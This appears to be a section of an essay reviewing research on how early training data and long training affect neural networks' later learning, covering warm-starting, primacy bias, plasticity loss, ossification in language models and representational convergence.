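Early data can do harm even if nothing is wrong with it. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained classifiers on a random half of a dataset until they had learned it, then on the whole dataset. They compared these warm-started classifiers with others that trained on the whole dataset from a random start. Both kinds learned the training images equally well, but the warm-started ones often did worse on new images:

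| Classifier and images | Accuracy from a random start | Accuracy from a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, 10 kinds of object | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Deep network, 100 kinds of object | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| Deep network, house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, 10 kinds of object | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Logistic regression has only one layer of weights, and its loss has no separate local minima where training can get stuck, so its starting point matters little. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to do some damage to the deep network.

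Ash and Adams noticed that unfamiliar examples produced much larger gradients in a warm-started network than familiar ones did, which may unbalance its learning. When they tried many learning rates and batch sizes, some warm-started networks matched networks trained from scratch. But these took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights. They seem to have caught up by forgetting their first round of training.

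Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, changes every weight before each new round:

new weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor makes a network less confident but mostly keeps its preferred answers, so it can still use what it learned. In their experiments this efficiently closed the gap with fresh networks.

So even if twins A and B had eventually read the same documents, the reading order could affect how well each answered questions about a different port.

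### Resetting the network but keeping the data

A self-directed learner that performs badly may have collected poor data, or it may have good data but be unable to learn from it. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) distinguished between these explanations using a simulated four-legged robot. The agent controlling the robot stored its experiences in a replay buffer and trained on them repeatedly.

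Nikishin and colleagues use the term primacy bias for a tendency to overfit early experiences that damages later learning. In one experiment, an agent collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and then went back to normal training. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million more data points. In another experiment, an agent performed badly because it made nine updates for every step it took in the simulation. A freshly initialised copy quickly learned to run well from the same agent's stored experiences, which shows that the failing agent had collected data good enough to learn from.

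To remedy this, they periodically reinitialise the last few layers of the network, or every layer if the network is small, while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of simulated robot tasks, resets raised the average score (excluding the top and bottom quarters of the results) from 501 to 656 for one algorithm and from 569 to 762 for another. On 26 Atari games, the same average rose from 0.38 to 0.48. Performance dropped after each reset but recovered quickly because the agent could relearn from its stored data. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

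A reset like this removes overfitting from the weights, but not the bias in the data. If A's buffer still contained its documents about silt, A would learn the same account again. It would, however, learn more readily from the excavation reports, because the network would no longer be overfitted to the documents it had read first.

### When networks stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn, whatever it learned first. They trained image classifiers on a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a single-layer network, or worse.

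In another test, a network learned 100 kinds of object, five at a time, and kept training on the old ones. Its earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind networks trained from scratch on the same images, and by the end it was 5% less accurate. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings had not changed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed every time.

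Many units (artificial neurons) in these networks had become dormant, meaning they were hardly ever active. The remaining units had become more alike, and the weights in the ant's network had grown steadily. Penalties on large weights helped in many cases, as did shrink and perturb. The best method was continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitialising a tiny proportion of the least used units. It preserved plasticity for as long as the researchers trained the networks. Dohare and colleagues conclude that a learner needs a continuing source of randomness as well as gradient descent.

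A loss of plasticity could preserve any disagreement A and B still had about the port when it set in, though it doesn't favour one account over another. If neither could learn much more after years of study, the library's contents would hardly change what they believed. Resets and random changes to the weights would then make later evidence more influential.

### Do large language models lose plasticity?

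Pretraining normally makes a language model much easier to teach. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on Python code. With 300,000 characters of Python, a pretrained model with 40 million parameters did as well as a model of the same size trained from scratch would have done with about 1,000 times as much Python.

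But Hernandez and colleagues also found a case where pretraining did harm. When more than 100 million characters of Python were available, their smallest models, with a million parameters, did better without pretraining. Even 10 or 100 times the data such a model would normally need didn't close the gap. They called this ossification and compared pretraining to a bad starting point from which a model struggles to recover. They didn't look for a remedy, and they warned that better training settings might remove the problem and that large models might behave differently. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) later reported deliberately producing ossification, but only with extreme repetition, where repeated tokens made up 90% of pretraining.

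Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence from larger models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on conversations, it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. They found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

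The proposed cause is that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile. When Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small models, the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also damaged those models more. Smaller updates did less damage but also limited what the model could learn. An overtrained copy of A might therefore learn the library well enough but lose more of its other knowledge.

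The learning rate schedule may partly explain why longer pretraining makes models more fragile. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that this makes models sharper, meaning that the loss rises faster when the weights change. Fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B changed its internal representations by a constant amount throughout pretraining until the learning rate began to fall, after which the change grew sharply. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, though, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of their small models and still found that longer training made them more fragile.

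Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity itself. They trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they tested how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. Training on other languages helped at first, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before this decline began was roughly

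T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that stores the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, which is consistent with what Springer and colleagues found.

Three smaller models declined even when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of language weren't the cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found growing weights, dormant units and attention heads that no longer did much, but none of these matched the decline in every model.

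The decline was small enough that differences between the training languages often hid it, and the formula is a long extrapolation. It would put Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, well past the start of its decline, yet developers have fine-tuned that model for many purposes. The measure also compares a model with its own earlier state, not with an untrained model, so a model in decline may still learn much faster than a new one.

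Some methods improve plasticity in language models too. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay in pretraining leads to larger gains from fine-tuning. *FIRE* (2026) reports that partially reinitialising the weights helped language models continue pretraining on new data, while a full reset did badly because the model lost too much of what it had learned. The robot agent could relearn everything from its buffer within a few thousand steps, but a language model would have to repeat its pretraining. A developer who wants to restore a model's plasticity will therefore usually keep much of what the initial data left in its weights.

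### Evidence that the path matters less

Several findings count against strong path dependence in language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to the Pythia family, giving it ten random seeds at each of five sizes. The seeds changed the order of the data and other random choices. Test scores, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. This suggests that A and its differently seeded double would turn out similar, which makes any gap between A and B easier to detect. But it can't show that the gap will close, because all ten runs at each size learned from the same text.

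Grokking can also replace early mechanisms completely. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small network that learned modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. The network first memorised its examples, then developed a general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally weight decay removed those answers. If something similar happens to factual beliefs, a learner that finds a better explanation of its evidence could lose an older one that had seemed settled.

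In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton compared networks that grokked with networks that improved steadily. In three simple tasks, both kinds of network learned the same features. For example, when classifying states of a simple model of a magnet, both learned to calculate the energy. But their encoding efficiency differed by up to a factor of ten. Like A and B in the u × v example, such networks might respond differently to further training, although Manning-Coe and colleagues don't report testing this.

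### Are models converging on one picture of the world?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models and image models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, so one can measure how far apart it places any two inputs. Huh and colleagues found that as the two kinds of model get larger, these distances become more similar between them, even though one kind learned from text and the other from pictures. If the hypothesis is right, differences in initial data should matter less as learners improve.

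The measurements are under dispute. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the data to measure the score that chance alone would produce. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still tended to have the same nearest neighbours for each input, but not the same distances between those neighbours. Two networks might both place "silt" next to "dredging" and "sandbank" and still organise the rest of their concepts quite differently.

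Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the effect, because it was applied to the best match among many pairs of layers. They consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the contrast between local and overall agreement is hard to interpret, because the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in how much of the structure they cover.

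*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, raises a different objection. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical structure, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models only 0.612. Some of the similarity between models therefore comes from their design, and training made them less alike. Trained models were most similar in how they processed their input and on hard problems they failed to solve, so their shared representations didn't lead to shared reasoning.

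Even if A and B converged completely in this way, they could still disagree about whether silt or raiders ended the port. That disagreement requires them to share much the same concepts of harbours, silt and raiders. The hypothesis is about how models organise concepts, and A and B differ in which claims they accept.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked a range of models to describe thousands of political figures. Western and non-Western models differed in how favourably they described prominent people in geopolitical conflicts, and the same model could describe a person more or less favourably depending on whether it was prompted in English or Chinese. The models differed in design as well as in their initial data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. The researchers also tested the models as released,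 before any long period of self-directed learning that might have narrowed these differences.
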